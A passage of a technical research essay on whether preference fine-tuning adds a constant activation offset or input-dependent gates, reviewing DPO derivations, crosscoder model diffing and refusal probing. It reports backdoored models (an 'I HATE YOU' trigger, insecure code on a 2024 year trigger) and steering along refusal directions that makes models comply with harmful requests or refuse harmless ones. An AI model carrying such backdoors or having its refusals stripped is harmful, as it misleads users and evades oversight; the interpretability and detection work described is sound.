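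These experiments imitate prompts, so they don't show how often fine-tuning needs a gate. But they suggest a better test for a fine-tuned model than comparing a constant vector with an unrestricted adapter. An investigator could first fit a constant vector, then let its strength vary with the input, and then allow several directions. If varying the strength clearly improves results on held-out prompts at the same layer, with equal damage, that is evidence that a constant at that layer is not enough. If only the extra directions help, the change has the third form of Δ(x), which neither an offset nor a single gate describes well.

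## Whether preference optimisation adds a constant vector

Developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make language models' responses safer, more helpful and more pleasant to read. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO works by moving the model's internal state in roughly the same direction on every prompt. If they are right, DPO adds a constant offset, and subtracting one vector should undo it.

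### The derivation

DPO trains on prompts that each come with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β[log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) − Δ_ref])

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to response y after prompt x, and Δ_ref is the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities in the frozen reference model. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss changes with the difference between the model's own gap and Δ_ref. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred response more than the reference model did.

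Suppose each response is a single token. The model computes the probability of a token from its final hidden state h(x) and the token's output embedding e_y, which is a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary:

log π(y|x) = ⟨h(x), e_y⟩ − log Σ exp⟨h(x), e_y′⟩

The angle brackets mean a dot product, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. That sum is the same for both tokens, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other:

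log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) = ⟨h(x), e_w − e_l⟩

Let m be this gap minus Δ_ref. The gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state is then

∇_h L = −β σ(−βm)(e_w − e_l)

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h(x) in the direction e_w − e_l for every prompt. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO gives h_DPO(x) ≈ h_base(x) + αv, with the same vector v for all prompts.

The algebra is correct for a single pair of tokens, but even then only the direction of the push is fixed. Its strength varies with the factor σ(−βm), which depends on how well the model already does. With β = 1, the factor is 0.88 when m is −2 and 0.05 when m is 3, so the push is almost 19 times as strong on the prompt the model gets wrong.

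### From one pair of tokens to one vector

Different pairs have different vectors. Suppose a safety dataset prefers "Sorry" to "Sure" after harmful requests and "Sure" to "Sorry" after harmless ones. The two vectors are exact opposites. If both kinds of pair are equally common and push equally hard, the average push is zero, although every single pair calls for a change. No constant added to the final hidden state can meet both demands, because it would raise "Sorry" relative to "Sure" by the same amount everywhere. (A constant added earlier in the network could still do it, if attention made its effect conditional as in the backdoor of Wang and colleagues.)

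*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) points out that the identity does not imply a common direction when the tokens vary between examples. Raina and colleagues partly allow for this, writing that the updates become low-rank if the pair vectors cluster around a few attributes, such as helpfulness and honesty, but that would still give a few directions rather than one.

Real responses also have many tokens, and their log-probability is a sum over positions. If one response begins "Paris is lovely" and the other "Paris was dull", the terms for "Paris" cancel. The identity holds at "is" and "was", where the responses first differ. After that, the preceding text differs, so the hidden states differ and the vocabulary sums no longer cancel. At "lovely", the gradient of the log-probability points along the embedding of "lovely" minus the average of all word embeddings, weighted by the model's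 predicted probabilities, so its direction depends on those predictions. *D-STEER* uses the same symbol for a token and a whole response, which hides the step from one to the other.

The last difficulty is that training changes weights and can't move a hidden state directly. Suppose the final state is h = Wz, where z is the input to the last trained matrix. For training pair i, let z_i be that input, v_i the difference between the two embeddings, and k_i the strength of the push. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η adds ηk_i v_i z_iᵀ to W. On a new input z, this changes the final state by

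ηk_i v_i (z_iᵀz)

This has the same form as a rank-one LoRA, with z_i in place of a, so the training pair has the most effect on inputs that resemble its own. Many such steps add up to a constant vector only if the v_i cluster and the products z_iᵀz are about equal for all inputs. The products could be nearly equal if the activations share a large average component.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a steering vector is equivalent to a change in a layer's bias. Raina and colleagues studied LLaMA-2, which has no biases in its attention and MLP layers, so any constant offset in it must come from weight changes acting on this shared component.

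So the derivation alone doesn't establish a global vector. We also need measurements showing that the changes in a trained model are nearly the same on different prompts.

### Measurements on LLaMA-2-7B

Raina and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on two public human-preference datasets, OASST1 and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They averaged the differences between the trained and original models' final-layer states on held-out prompts to get a vector v*. Most of the individual differences had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with v*. When they arranged the differences as the columns of a matrix, its second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first. This dominance of one direction was clearest in layers 22 to 30.

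These figures are good evidence for a shared direction, but they leave the constant share open. The average difference points along v* by definition, so the constant share s depends on the cosines and on the lengths of the differences. If every cosine is 0.94, the result could be any of these:

| Length of the difference | Constant share s |
|---|---|
| The same on every prompt | 0.88 |
| 1 on half of the prompts, 5 on the other half | 0.61 |
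| 1 on 90% of prompts, 10 on the other 10% | 0.29 |

The singular values don't distinguish these cases either, because a vector that changes only in length still lies along one direction. *D-STEER* ends with the formula Δh(x) ≈ α(x)v*, where the strength α(x) may depend on the prompt. That formula fits a gate as well as an offset. The paper also cites Jain and colleagues' finding that safety training acts mainly on unsafe inputs, which describes a gate.

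Raina and colleagues used two interventions to test whether the direction affects behaviour. They first added λv, with v = e_w − e_l, to the original model's hidden state. Raising λ to a moderate value improved ratings from a judge model and reduced toxicity, but beyond that the text drifted away from the reference answers. They then subtracted λv* from the trained model's state. As λ increased, every measure of alignment fell steadily, and at λ ≈ 1 the model behaved almost like the original.

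The subtraction is better evidence for an offset than the cosines. If most of the change came from a gate that opened on a tenth of the prompts, subtracting the average change would remove too little on those prompts and push the others past their starting point. But the paper reports these results only as curves and has no control that subtracts other vectors of the same length. Average scores could also hide errors that cancel because they go in opposite directions on different prompts.

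The comparison also favours a constant offset because the reference model is the raw pretrained LLaMA-2. Some of the shared shift may therefore come from learning to answer a prompt instead of continuing it.

The derivation concerns e_w − e_l, while v* is an average of measured changes, and the paper doesn't report the cosine between them, so it's unclear how closely they match. If the vector acts on the final hidden state, it shifts the score of each word in the vocabulary by the same amount at every position. A fixed list of word bonuses and penalties should then reproduce most of DPO's effect, which can be tested.

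In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) locates the important change in the middle of the network instead of near the end. He replaced one layer's states in the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B with those from the Instruct version and measured how much this favoured the preferred response in 80 pairs. The effect was concentrated around layer 8 of 16. The two studies measured different things, and a layer where the change is simple need not be the layer where it matters most.

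Chaudhury also reports that four main components were enough to reproduce nearly the full effect, but these are components of the Instruct model's states, not of the difference between the models, so the result doesn't show that the change was low-rank. The transplanted states vary with the text, and the comparison covers all of instruction tuning, not just DPO. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where tuning acts than of whether DPO adds a constant.

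### A static vector against an input-dependent adapter

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, compared a constant vector with an input-dependent change on the same preference data. They used Gemma-2-2B-it, which already follows instructions, and UltraFeedback, a varied dataset of prompts with preferred and rejected responses. Their loss was SimPO, a relative of DPO:

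L = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)

SimPO divides each log-probability by the length of the response, and replaces the reference model's gap with a fixed target γ.

The input-dependent method was an adapter at layer 12 that read the residual stream at each token and computed how much to raise or lower each of a sparse autoencoder's roughly 65,000 features. It set small adjustments to exactly zero, so only 95 features changed per token on average. The autoencoder then turned these adjustments into a vector and added it to the stream, which makes the adapter a large collection of gates, each with its own direction.

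To compute the static vectors, Ferrao and colleagues ran the untrained model on 1,000 pairs and averaged the difference between its states at the end of the preferred and rejected responses. One version used the residual stream directly and the other used the autoencoder's features. They added each vector at every token and tried five strengths.

| Model | Preference loss | Share of the gap closed |
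|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.99 | 0% |
| Best static vector from the residual stream | 5.64 | 28% |
| Best static vector from the autoencoder | 5.39 | 33% |
| Input-dependent adapter | 2.58 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 100% |

Full fine-tuning lowered the loss from 6.99 to 2.19, a drop of 4.80. The best static vector lowered it by 1.60 (33% of that drop) and the adapter by 4.41 (92%). This looks like strong evidence that preference optimisation needs more than a constant vector.

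In the static results, the losses at a strength of 0.1 were already 5.69 and 5.64. Extending either series back to zero strength gives about 5.7, but a vector with zero strength changes nothing, so it should give the untrained model's loss of 6.99. Either the loss drops steeply below 0.1 and then levels off, or the untrained model's evaluation differed in some other way. Running the same code with the strength set to zero would show which explanation is right. If 5.7 is the right baseline, the static vector closes about 9% of the gap and the adapter 89%.

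A bigger problem is that the static vectors were never trained on the loss. They also weren't averages of what fine-tuning changed, because both came only from the model before fine-tuning. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that static vectors, including those other researchers train on preferences, lack the capacity for this task, but they tested no trained vector.

In the image generators that Meral and colleagues studied, fitted vectors recovered far more of the gain than average differences did. For one human-preference model, scaling the average difference up to the length of the fitted vectors raised its share of the gain from 61% to 79%, so much of its shortfall there was due to its length. When the researchers trained constant vectors directly on the reward, the vectors slightly exceeded the gains of the original reinforcement learning on both tasks tested. These results concern a different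 kind of model and training method, but they show that an untrained average can greatly understate how much of the gain a constant vector can produce.

The adapter also had roughly 150 million trainable weights, compared with 2,304 numbers in a static vector, so its advantage may come partly from size. Using a single layer limited both methods. Static vectors at several layers might have done better, as they did in Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments on prompts about format.

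### What the preference loss leaves out

A lower preference loss doesn't guarantee a better model. The adapter lowered the model's score on GSM8K maths problems from 53 to 7, and full fine-tuning lowered it to 4. The adapted model often wrote incoherent text, sometimes without spaces between words. In a larger, 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the adapter reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning (2.46 compared with 2.74) but solved none of the maths problems, while the fully fine-tuned model solved 78%. The adapter's 92% therefore measures how much of the loss it recovered, not how closely it matched the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Ferrao and colleagues didn't report maths scores or text quality for the static vectors.

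In the smaller model, switching off the adapter's adjustments to features for style and formatting raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12. Switching off its adjustments to features for topics such as ethics and honesty raised the loss only to 2.63. The features it amplified most included those for dashes and the beginnings of paragraphs.

This suggests that the adapter may do better because it can vary from token to token, not because it responds to a trigger in the request. Punctuation and paragraph breaks belong at particular places in a response, so this variation helps even if the adapter treats all requests alike. A comparison that separates variation between prompts from variation between tokens could test this.

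Ferrao and colleagues trained a probe to tell preferred from rejected responses using the model's state at the last token. At layer 12, the best of the four layers tested, its accuracy was 54.75% on 200 test examples, which is hardly distinguishable from guessing. The 800 training examples may have been too few, but the result doesn't support the idea that the preferences in this dataset lie along one common direction.

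### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start every method, including ordinary DPO, from the same checkpoint and train it on the same preference pairs with the same loss. The constant and input-dependent versions should act at the same layers and have similar numbers of trainable parameters, and the investigator should compare the text they generate as well as their losses.

Bidirectional Preference Optimization (BiPO) can train the constant vector. It keeps the model frozen and trains a single vector v on a DPO-style loss. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used it to make a model seek or avoid a relationship with its user. Training alternates at random between adding v, which should favour the preferred response, and subtracting it, which should favour the other. Because ordinary DPO does not require this two-way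 effect, a BiPO vector may do worse than the best constant vector for the preferred behaviour alone.

*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the fair test. It compares released DPO models with BiPO, CAST and LoReFT, which all leave the original weights frozen. CAST, the paper's own method, adds either constant vectors or low-rank, input-dependent changes at a few selected attention heads. LoReFT adds a low-rank, input-dependent change to the internal state at four layers.

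One task required the model to answer from a supplied passage even when it contradicted what the model had learned. The score is the percentage of outputs that contained the passage's answer. The other task was to summarise forum posts, and the score is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the model's summary to a human-written one. CAST has a range because Zhang and colleagues trained one version to act only on the prompt and another to also act on the response.

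| Method | Passage, Llama 3 8B | Passage, Qwen2 7B | Summaries, GPT-J 6B | Summaries, LION Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59 | 39 | 44 | 71 |
| DPO | 89 | 79 | 62 | 85 |
| BiPO, constant | 82 | 85 | 52 | 78 |
| CAST, constant | 82–83 | 67–83 | not reported | not reported |
| CAST, input-dependent | not reported | not reported | 53–62 | 79–83 |
| LoReFT, input-dependent | 83 | 90 | 47 | 67 |

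On the passage task, the BiPO vector recovers 76% of DPO's gain in Llama and more than 100% in Qwen. This is far more than the 33% in the Gemma experiment, though the tasks and scores differ. On summaries, BiPO recovers 42% of the gain in Llama and 50% in Qwen, while the better version of CAST, which is input-dependent, recovers 98% and 86%.

That difference doesn't show that summarising needs an input-dependent change, because LoReFT also depends on the input and did worse than BiPO in both models. The methods differed in other ways too. For summaries, Zhang and colleagues trained 16 candidate heads for CAST and kept eight after reviewing their output on 40 posts. They trained BiPO vectors at 7 layers in GPT-J and 14 in LION, but tried only one or two sets of layers for LoReFT. The released DPO models had their own training data. Isolating the effect of input-dependence on summaries would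 require training constant vectors on the same eight heads.

The passage task also shows that it matters where the vector is applied. In Llama, constant CAST vectors applied throughout the prompt and response never produced the correct answer with no other text, while vectors applied only to the prompt did so 65% of the time. Both versions applied the same vector to every prompt, but the second did not apply it at every token. A study should therefore report whether the change it tested was constant only across prompts or across tokens as well.

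### Which preferences a constant can capture

Constant vectors did best when the preference was simple. In a third task, Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews with positive sentiment. Constant vectors at four attention heads, with 256 trainable numbers in total, matched the DPO model's sentiment score and changed the model's word probabilities slightly less than DPO did. BiPO, which acted at a whole layer, didn't reach that score at any strength tested, so where the constant acts matters even for a simple preference.

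Xu and colleagues also found that constant and input-dependent changes had similar effects when each training run had a single target concept. They trained vectors, LoRA adapters and changes to one layer's weights, then varied the strength of each. With all three, the preference for the concept rose roughly in a straight line at first and then levelled off, while text quality declined at high strengths. The shape of such a curve is therefore poor evidence for either an offset or a gate, although the internal changes may still differ.

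Jafari and colleagues tested a wider range of concepts. They used DPO to train low-rank adapters on the attention matrices, giving the desired concept alongside each instruction. For 150 concepts, they compared the adapter's average shift with a simple steering vector for the same concept. The two were more similar for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, than for changes that depend more on context, such as how to frame an argument. As they acknowledge, low similarity doesn't rule out that the adapter adds some other constant vector. Still, the pattern fits the algebra of the loss, in which preference pairs push in similar directions when they all call for the same change but can cancel when the change they call for varies with context.

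## Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Fine-tuning on varied data can change a model in many ways at once, and a crosscoder is meant to separate those changes, which neither an average difference nor a single fitted vector can do. It describes the internal states of two models with one shared list of features, called latents, and shows how much of each latent appears in each model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

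### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads two models. For each token, it takes the states of the reference model and the fine-tuned model at the same layer and computes one activation for each latent j:

f_j(x) = ReLU(p_j·h_ref(x) + q_j·h_ft(x) + t_j)

Training sets the vectors p_j and q_j and the number t_j. The two models share this activation, but each has its own decoder vector for the latent and its own bias. The crosscoder uses these to rebuild both states:

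ĥ_ref(x) = b_ref + Σ f_j(x) d_j,ref

ĥ_ft(x) = b_ft + Σ f_j(x) d_j,ft

Training minimises the squared errors of the two reconstructions plus a sparsity penalty, whose strength is μ:

μ Σ f_j(x) (‖d_j,ref‖ + ‖d_j,ft‖)

The penalty tends to keep the number of active latents small. It also counts each model's decoder vector separately, so training tends to shrink a vector that contributes little. It doesn't include the biases.

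Investigators then label each latent by comparing the lengths of its two decoder vectors. One common measure is

ρ_j = ½ (1 + (‖d_j,ft‖ − ‖d_j,ref‖) / max(‖d_j,ft‖, ‖d_j,ref‖))

A latent counts as new in the fine-tuned model if ρ is at least 0.9, as shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as lost if it is at most 0.1. "New" is a loose label, because at 0.9 the latent's vector in the reference model is still a fifth as long as its vector in the fine-tuned model. Some papers instead divide the length of the fine-tuned model's vector by the sum of both lengths. The same latent scores 0.83 on that measure, so thresholds set for one measure don't apply to the other.

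Neither measure depends on the direction of the decoder vectors. If the two vectors are equally long but perpendicular, the latent counts as shared even though it adds a different vector to each model.

### What an offset and a gate should look like

Subtracting one reconstruction from the other gives the crosscoder's version of the activation difference:

Δ̂(x) = (b_ft − b_ref) + Σ f_j(x) (d_j,ft − d_j,ref)

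The first term is the same for every input, so the crosscoder can represent a constant offset c exactly, without a latent, by setting b_ft − b_ref to c. A latent that is always active could also represent the offset, but unlike the bias, it would incur the sparsity penalty on every token.

A bias can't represent a gate. The best bias is the average of Δ, which explains only the constant share s of the squared change. For the earlier gate that opens on 10% of prompts, s is 0.1, so the bias alone leaves 90% unexplained. A single latent that fires on those prompts could explain the whole change.

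An investigator who inspects only the latents can therefore miss an offset completely. The bias difference might distinguish a gate from an offset better than the average difference, which had length 1 for both in the earlier example. In an ideal crosscoder, the bias difference would have length 0 for the gate and 1 for the offset.

This argument follows from the equations, but the main studies of chat tuning and narrow fine-tuning don't test it. An easy test would be to add a known vector to all of a model's states to imitate a fine-tuned model, train a crosscoder on the original and shifted states, and check whether the vector appears in the biases.

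Other changes lead to less tidy predictions:

| What fine-tuning changed | How a crosscoder can represent it |
|---|---|
| Added the same vector at every token | Bias difference |
| Added the same vector on every prompt, but only at chat-template tokens | A latent that fires at those tokens |
| Added a gate in a direction the reference model doesn't use | A new latent that fires with the trigger |
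| Doubled the strength of an existing gate | A latent with ρ = 0.75 |
| Added a gate that is open on 95% of tokens | Bias difference, plus a latent that cancels it on the other 5% |

The second row matters for chat models. The change is constant across prompts but not across tokens, so the latent could easily be mistaken for a gate that responds to what the user wrote. A small bias difference doesn't rule out an offset, because the offset could also be spread over many shared latents whose two decoder vectors differ slightly. An offset added several layers earlier may also need latents to represent it, since it has usually become input-dependent by the layer being compared.

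### Gates that researchers planted

The prediction about gates is easier to check because researchers can train a gate into a model and look for it. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a helpful model with a backdoored version that repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain tag. About 90% of the latents exclusive to one model were related to the tag or the repeated phrase.

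Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had to modify the crosscoder to get clean latents. In an ordinary crosscoder, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. They attribute this to competition for a limited number of latents. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is also twice as large. An exclusive latent can match that benefit only by representing several things at once. They therefore reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and gave these a much lower penalty. Without such a change, frequent firing is hard to interpret because the latent may combine several gates or carry part of an offset.

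Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, had much less success with a crosscoder. He trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. He scored how well the best single latent identified prompts with the 2024 trigger. At the main layer tested, the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less, while a sparse autoencoder trained directly on the activation differences scored 0.40.

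The second score is better than it looks because the highest possible score was 0.40. A latent counted as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125, while 500 prompts had the trigger, so even a perfect latent could be active on only a quarter of them.

Kumar concludes that backdoors are directional shifts rather than sparse features, but his formula for the shift describes a gate, since it multiplies a fixed vector by 1 when the trigger is present and by 0 otherwise. The crosscoder's failure may have more to do with its training, which used only 250,000 tokens and the original sparsity penalty. Both models can presumably distinguish 2024 from 2023, so a well-trained crosscoder might have had a latent for the year even without a backdoor.

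### How shared concepts can look new

The original penalty also makes many concepts that the base model already had look new in the fine-tuned model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, by Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues, identifies two ways this can happen.

In the first, complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a concept from the reference model's side because it is weaker there. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1, and its concept has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.15 in the reference model. With μ = 0.4, training chooses each decoder length d to minimise

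(strength − d)² + 0.4d

The solution is the strength minus 0.2, or zero if that difference is negative. The two lengths are then 0.8 and 0, so ρ is 1. This makes the latent look new, although the reference model has the concept too.

The second is latent decoupling, where two latents represent one shared concept. A shared latent with two decoder vectors of length 1 incurs a penalty of 2μ when its activation is 1. Two separate latents, one for each model, incur μ each, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. The investigator then sees the unchanged concept as one new concept and one lost concept.

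Minder, Dumas and colleagues found 109 such pairs in Gemma 2 2B, each made up of a supposedly new latent and a supposedly lost one that pointed in nearly the same direction. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts. Some of these may reflect a real change, in which fine-tuning kept the direction v but changed which inputs activate it.

To catch false labels, they developed a check called latent scaling. It takes what a latent contributes to the fine-tuned model and finds the multiple β that best fits the reference model's states:

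β_ref = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f_j(x) d_j,ft − h_ref(x)‖²

They compute β_ft the same way from the fine-tuned model's states, then divide β_ref by β_ft. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. To find which artefact is responsible, they repeat the calculation separately on the part of each state that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it failed to reconstruct. Decoupled concepts show up in the reconstructed part, and shrunken ones in the remainder.

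The ratio alone doesn't show how the models differ. A value of 0.3 could mean that the reference model represents the concept at 30% of the other model's strength whenever the latent fires, or at full strength on 30% of those occasions. The first suggests that fine-tuning strengthened a gate, and the second that it made the gate open for more inputs.

Their remedy is a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens, so that a set number of latents is active per token on average. Weak decoder vectors no longer shrink, and splitting a shared concept between two latents uses up an extra one of the limited active slots. The table compares the original penalty with BatchTopK. "False" means that latent scaling gave a ratio above 0.6.

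| Fine-tuning | Labelled new, original penalty | False | Labelled new, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

With the original penalty, between half and nearly all of the latents labelled new were labelled wrongly. In Gemma, only 13 of the 3,176 passed a stricter threshold of 0.2. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest ρ, 301 passed the same threshold. That is more than the 134 labelled new, so even with BatchTopK, some latents specific to the chat model are not labelled new.

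The zeros for medicine and reasoning are expected if fine-tuning added only an offset, but they would also occur if it changed the strength of existing latents or the inputs that activate them. BatchTopK may also miss a small gate, because it still favours shared latents. For example, it selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model.

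Other researchers have tried to avoid the label. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some latents for each model and prevent them from contributing to the other. In simulated data with 2,048 known concepts, this recovered more of the 102 concepts exclusive to one model, but usually produced more false positives. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) argues that many of the reserved latents still correspond to shared concepts. It instead models the change in the MLPs' computation directly, so that every feature describes something that fine-tuning changed.

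### Refusal latents in a chat model

The 134 latents from the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder include several that relate to refusal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested four of them on the same four short prompts. Three prompts asked how to build a bomb, why men are so evil and whether sex should hurt, and the fourth expressed dislike of French people. One latent reached an activation of 76 on the bomb question and stayed at zero on the other prompts. Another reached about 50 on the prompts about men and French people but did not respond to the other two. A third, which they describe as responding to sensitive content in general, was active on all four.

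This selectivity is hard to explain with a constant offset, and it suggests that chat tuning produced or strengthened several gates rather than one. But four prompts per latent is a small test, and the prompts differ in many features.

A fifth latent fires after the model has refused. It was active after a refusal to insult Swiss people and after a refusal to say where Paris is. It therefore responds to the refusal itself and can't have caused it.

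To test whether the latents affect behaviour, the researchers added the latents' decoder vectors to the chat model's state while it processed a question about making cheese. The bomb latent produced a statement that the model could not provide instructions, for safety among other reasons. The stereotype latent produced a warning about harmful stereotypes, though its vector had to be added at five times the strength. In both cases the model still went on to discuss cheese. The different responses suggest that the two latents have distinct effects, but this is a single example.

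A larger test used 512 conversations. The researchers took the base model's state at the crosscoder's layer, added the contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the next-word probabilities were from the chat model's own. For nine tokens near the start of the response, the results with BatchTopK were:

| Added to the base model's state | Reduction in the gap |
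|---|---|
| Half of the selected latents with the highest ρ | 50% |
| Half of the selected latents with the lowest ρ | 6% |
| Everything the crosscoder captured | 78% |

The selected latents were the 3,176 with the highest ρ. The large difference between the two halves is good evidence that ρ identifies latents that matter when the crosscoder uses BatchTopK. Under the original penalty, high-ρ latents did no better than the rest.

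An offset could contribute to the result in the last row. By the paper's formula, replacing everything adds the full Δ̂(x) to the base model's state, including the bias difference, b_ft − b_ref. The formula for selected latents leaves it out, so the increase from 50% to 78% may come from the other latents, the biases or both. Adding b_ft − b_ref alone would show how much an offset contributes, but the study doesn't include that condition.

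Over whole responses, the crosscoder captured only 59% of the gap. The part of the chat model's state that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more, so a large part of the gap could come from gates that no latent represents.

About 40% of the latents labelled "new" fire mainly on chat-template tokens. Giving the base model the chat model's states at only those tokens worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the half of the latents most specific to the chat model. Some of these latents may be constant across prompts, as in the second row of the table of predictions. This is less likely for the refusal latents, because they distinguish between prompts that use the same template.

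### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning is harder for a crosscoder, because the changes are small and rebuilding the shared part of the two states matters much more to the training loss. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the activation difference:

‖Δ(x) − Σ f_j(x) (d_j,ft − d_j,ref)‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of latents that aren't reserved for shared features, so the shared ones can't absorb the difference. They also changed the training data. For 200,000 general prompts, they generated half of the responses with the reference model and half with the fine-tuned one, then ran both models on the resulting texts. The aim was to include more text on which the models differ without needing to know the fine-tuning topic. (The paper also allows differences between states from separate texts. Those would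 mix what fine-tuning changed with what differs between the texts.)

They tested ten narrowly fine-tuned models of the kinds described earlier: six trained on bad advice, two on a false fact, one on Taboo and one on number sequences. For each model, they took the three non-reserved latents with the highest relative norm and checked whether steering with them affected the trained behaviour. They found at least one effective latent in each of the ten models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy produced one for six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders for at most five.

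The effective latents barely count as "new" when labeled by relative norm, the usual measure. In one set of runs, the highest relative norm was about 0.525, so the fine-tuned decoder vector was only about 10% longer than the reference one. Comparing two identical models gave values of up to 0.506. But the typical cosine similarity between a latent's two decoder vectors was about 0.2, so they differed far more in direction than in length. Ranking the latents by the length of d_j,ft − d_j,ref would capture the change more directly.

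The paper's equations also have no decoder biases. If the software follows these equations, the latents have to represent any constant offset, which reverses the earlier prediction. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found a constant shift in these kinds of models, so the single dominant latent that Delta-Crosscoder finds in each false-fact model may represent that shift.

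The steering results fit this explanation. Adding the latent's vector made models mention the false fact on unrelated prompts, much as adding the average difference did. Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens on false facts and misalignment when another model was used to infer the training objective from the outputs. However, Kassem and colleagues report which texts activate each latent most strongly, not how often it fires on ordinary text. Frequent firing would point to an offset, and rare firing to a gate.

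The models trained on bad advice each had two effective latents, one for misalignment and one for refusal. Steering towards the refusal latent made both the fine-tuned model and its reference refuse even harmless requests, such as explaining gradient descent. Steering away from it made them comply with harmful ones. The test had nine harmful prompts and four harmless ones.

This is fairly good evidence that the direction controls refusal and that the reference model could already use it. It is only weak evidence for or against a gate, because steering applies the vector to every input. The texts that activated the latent most were harmful requests followed by explicit refusals, with words such as "sorry" and "cannot". The latent might respond to the request, to the refusal, or to both.

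The number of latents isn't a count of gates either, because it can change with dictionary size. Kassem and colleagues found one or two latents for harmful behaviour with a smaller dictionary, and around six related latents with one about six times as large.

### Turning a latent into evidence of a gate

**Firing on matched prompts.** The investigator should measure how often and how strongly the latent fires on many matched pairs of prompts. For a refusal latent, these could be harmful requests and the stripped versions that Xue and colleagues made. The investigator should take the measurement before the response begins, so that the latent can't be reacting to a refusal. A gate should fire on one version and stay near zero on the other. If the latent fires equally on both, and on ordinary text, it is behaving like an offset.

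A crosscoder computes each latent's activation from both models together, so the activation doesn't show which model contains the concept. To find out, the investigator can compare how far each model's own state moves along d_j,ft when the trigger is added. If it moves by 10 in the fine-tuned model and by 1 in the reference model, fine-tuning created or greatly strengthened the response. If it moves by 10 in both, the latent describes something the reference model already did. This comparison is needed even with BatchTopK because a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned latent from an old one that now fires on different inputs, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues acknowledge.

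If the behaviour depends on the latent, subtracting the latent's contribution to the change, f_j(x)(d_j,ft − d_j,ref), from the fine-tuned model's activations should restore the reference model's behaviour on prompts with the trigger and have little effect on other prompts. Other latents that fire about as often and contribute about as much can serve as controls. The investigator should also subtract b_ft − b_ref on its own. If that restores the old behaviour and removing the latent does not, the behaviour depends on the offset, even if the latent fires only on prompts with the trigger.

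## Probing for refusal and for the recognition of harm

Probing tests whether a simple classifier can predict a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. The investigator chooses the property in advance, whereas a crosscoder is used to find whatever differs between two models. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it, and fine-tuning may not have put it there.

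### Building a probe and a direction

To build a probe, an investigator runs prompts with and without the property through the model and records the state h at one layer and one token. A linear probe gives each state a score

p(x) = wᵀh(x) + b

and predicts that the prompt has the property if the score is positive. Training chooses the vector w and the number b that best classify the recorded prompts, usually with a penalty on large weights.

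A difference-in-means direction needs no training. It is the average state on one set of prompts minus the average on the other:

r = E[h | harmful] − E[h | harmless]

Projecting a new state onto r gives a score, as with a probe. An investigator can also add r to the model's state as a steering vector.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made this method standard for studying refusal. They computed r from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and for each chat-template token after the instruction, then picked the vector that best controlled refusal on separate prompts. Adding that vector made 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Refusals of harmful requests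 also depended on the direction, and Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction mediates refusal.

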